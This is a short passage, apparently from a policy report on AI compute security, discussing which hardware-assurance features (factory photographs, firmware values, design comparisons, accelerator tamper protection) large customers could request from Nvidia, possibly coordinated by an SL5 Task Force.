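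Some requests, such as factory photographs and firmware values, would require no change to the product, and an owner could reasonably make them a condition of its next purchase. Design comparisons and tamper protection for accelerators would require Nvidia to share secrets or change its chips. Nvidia would be more likely to agree if several large customers asked for the same features, and the SL5 Task Force could help them agree on a list. They would need to ask before Nvidia settles the design of the chips they expect to buy in 2028.
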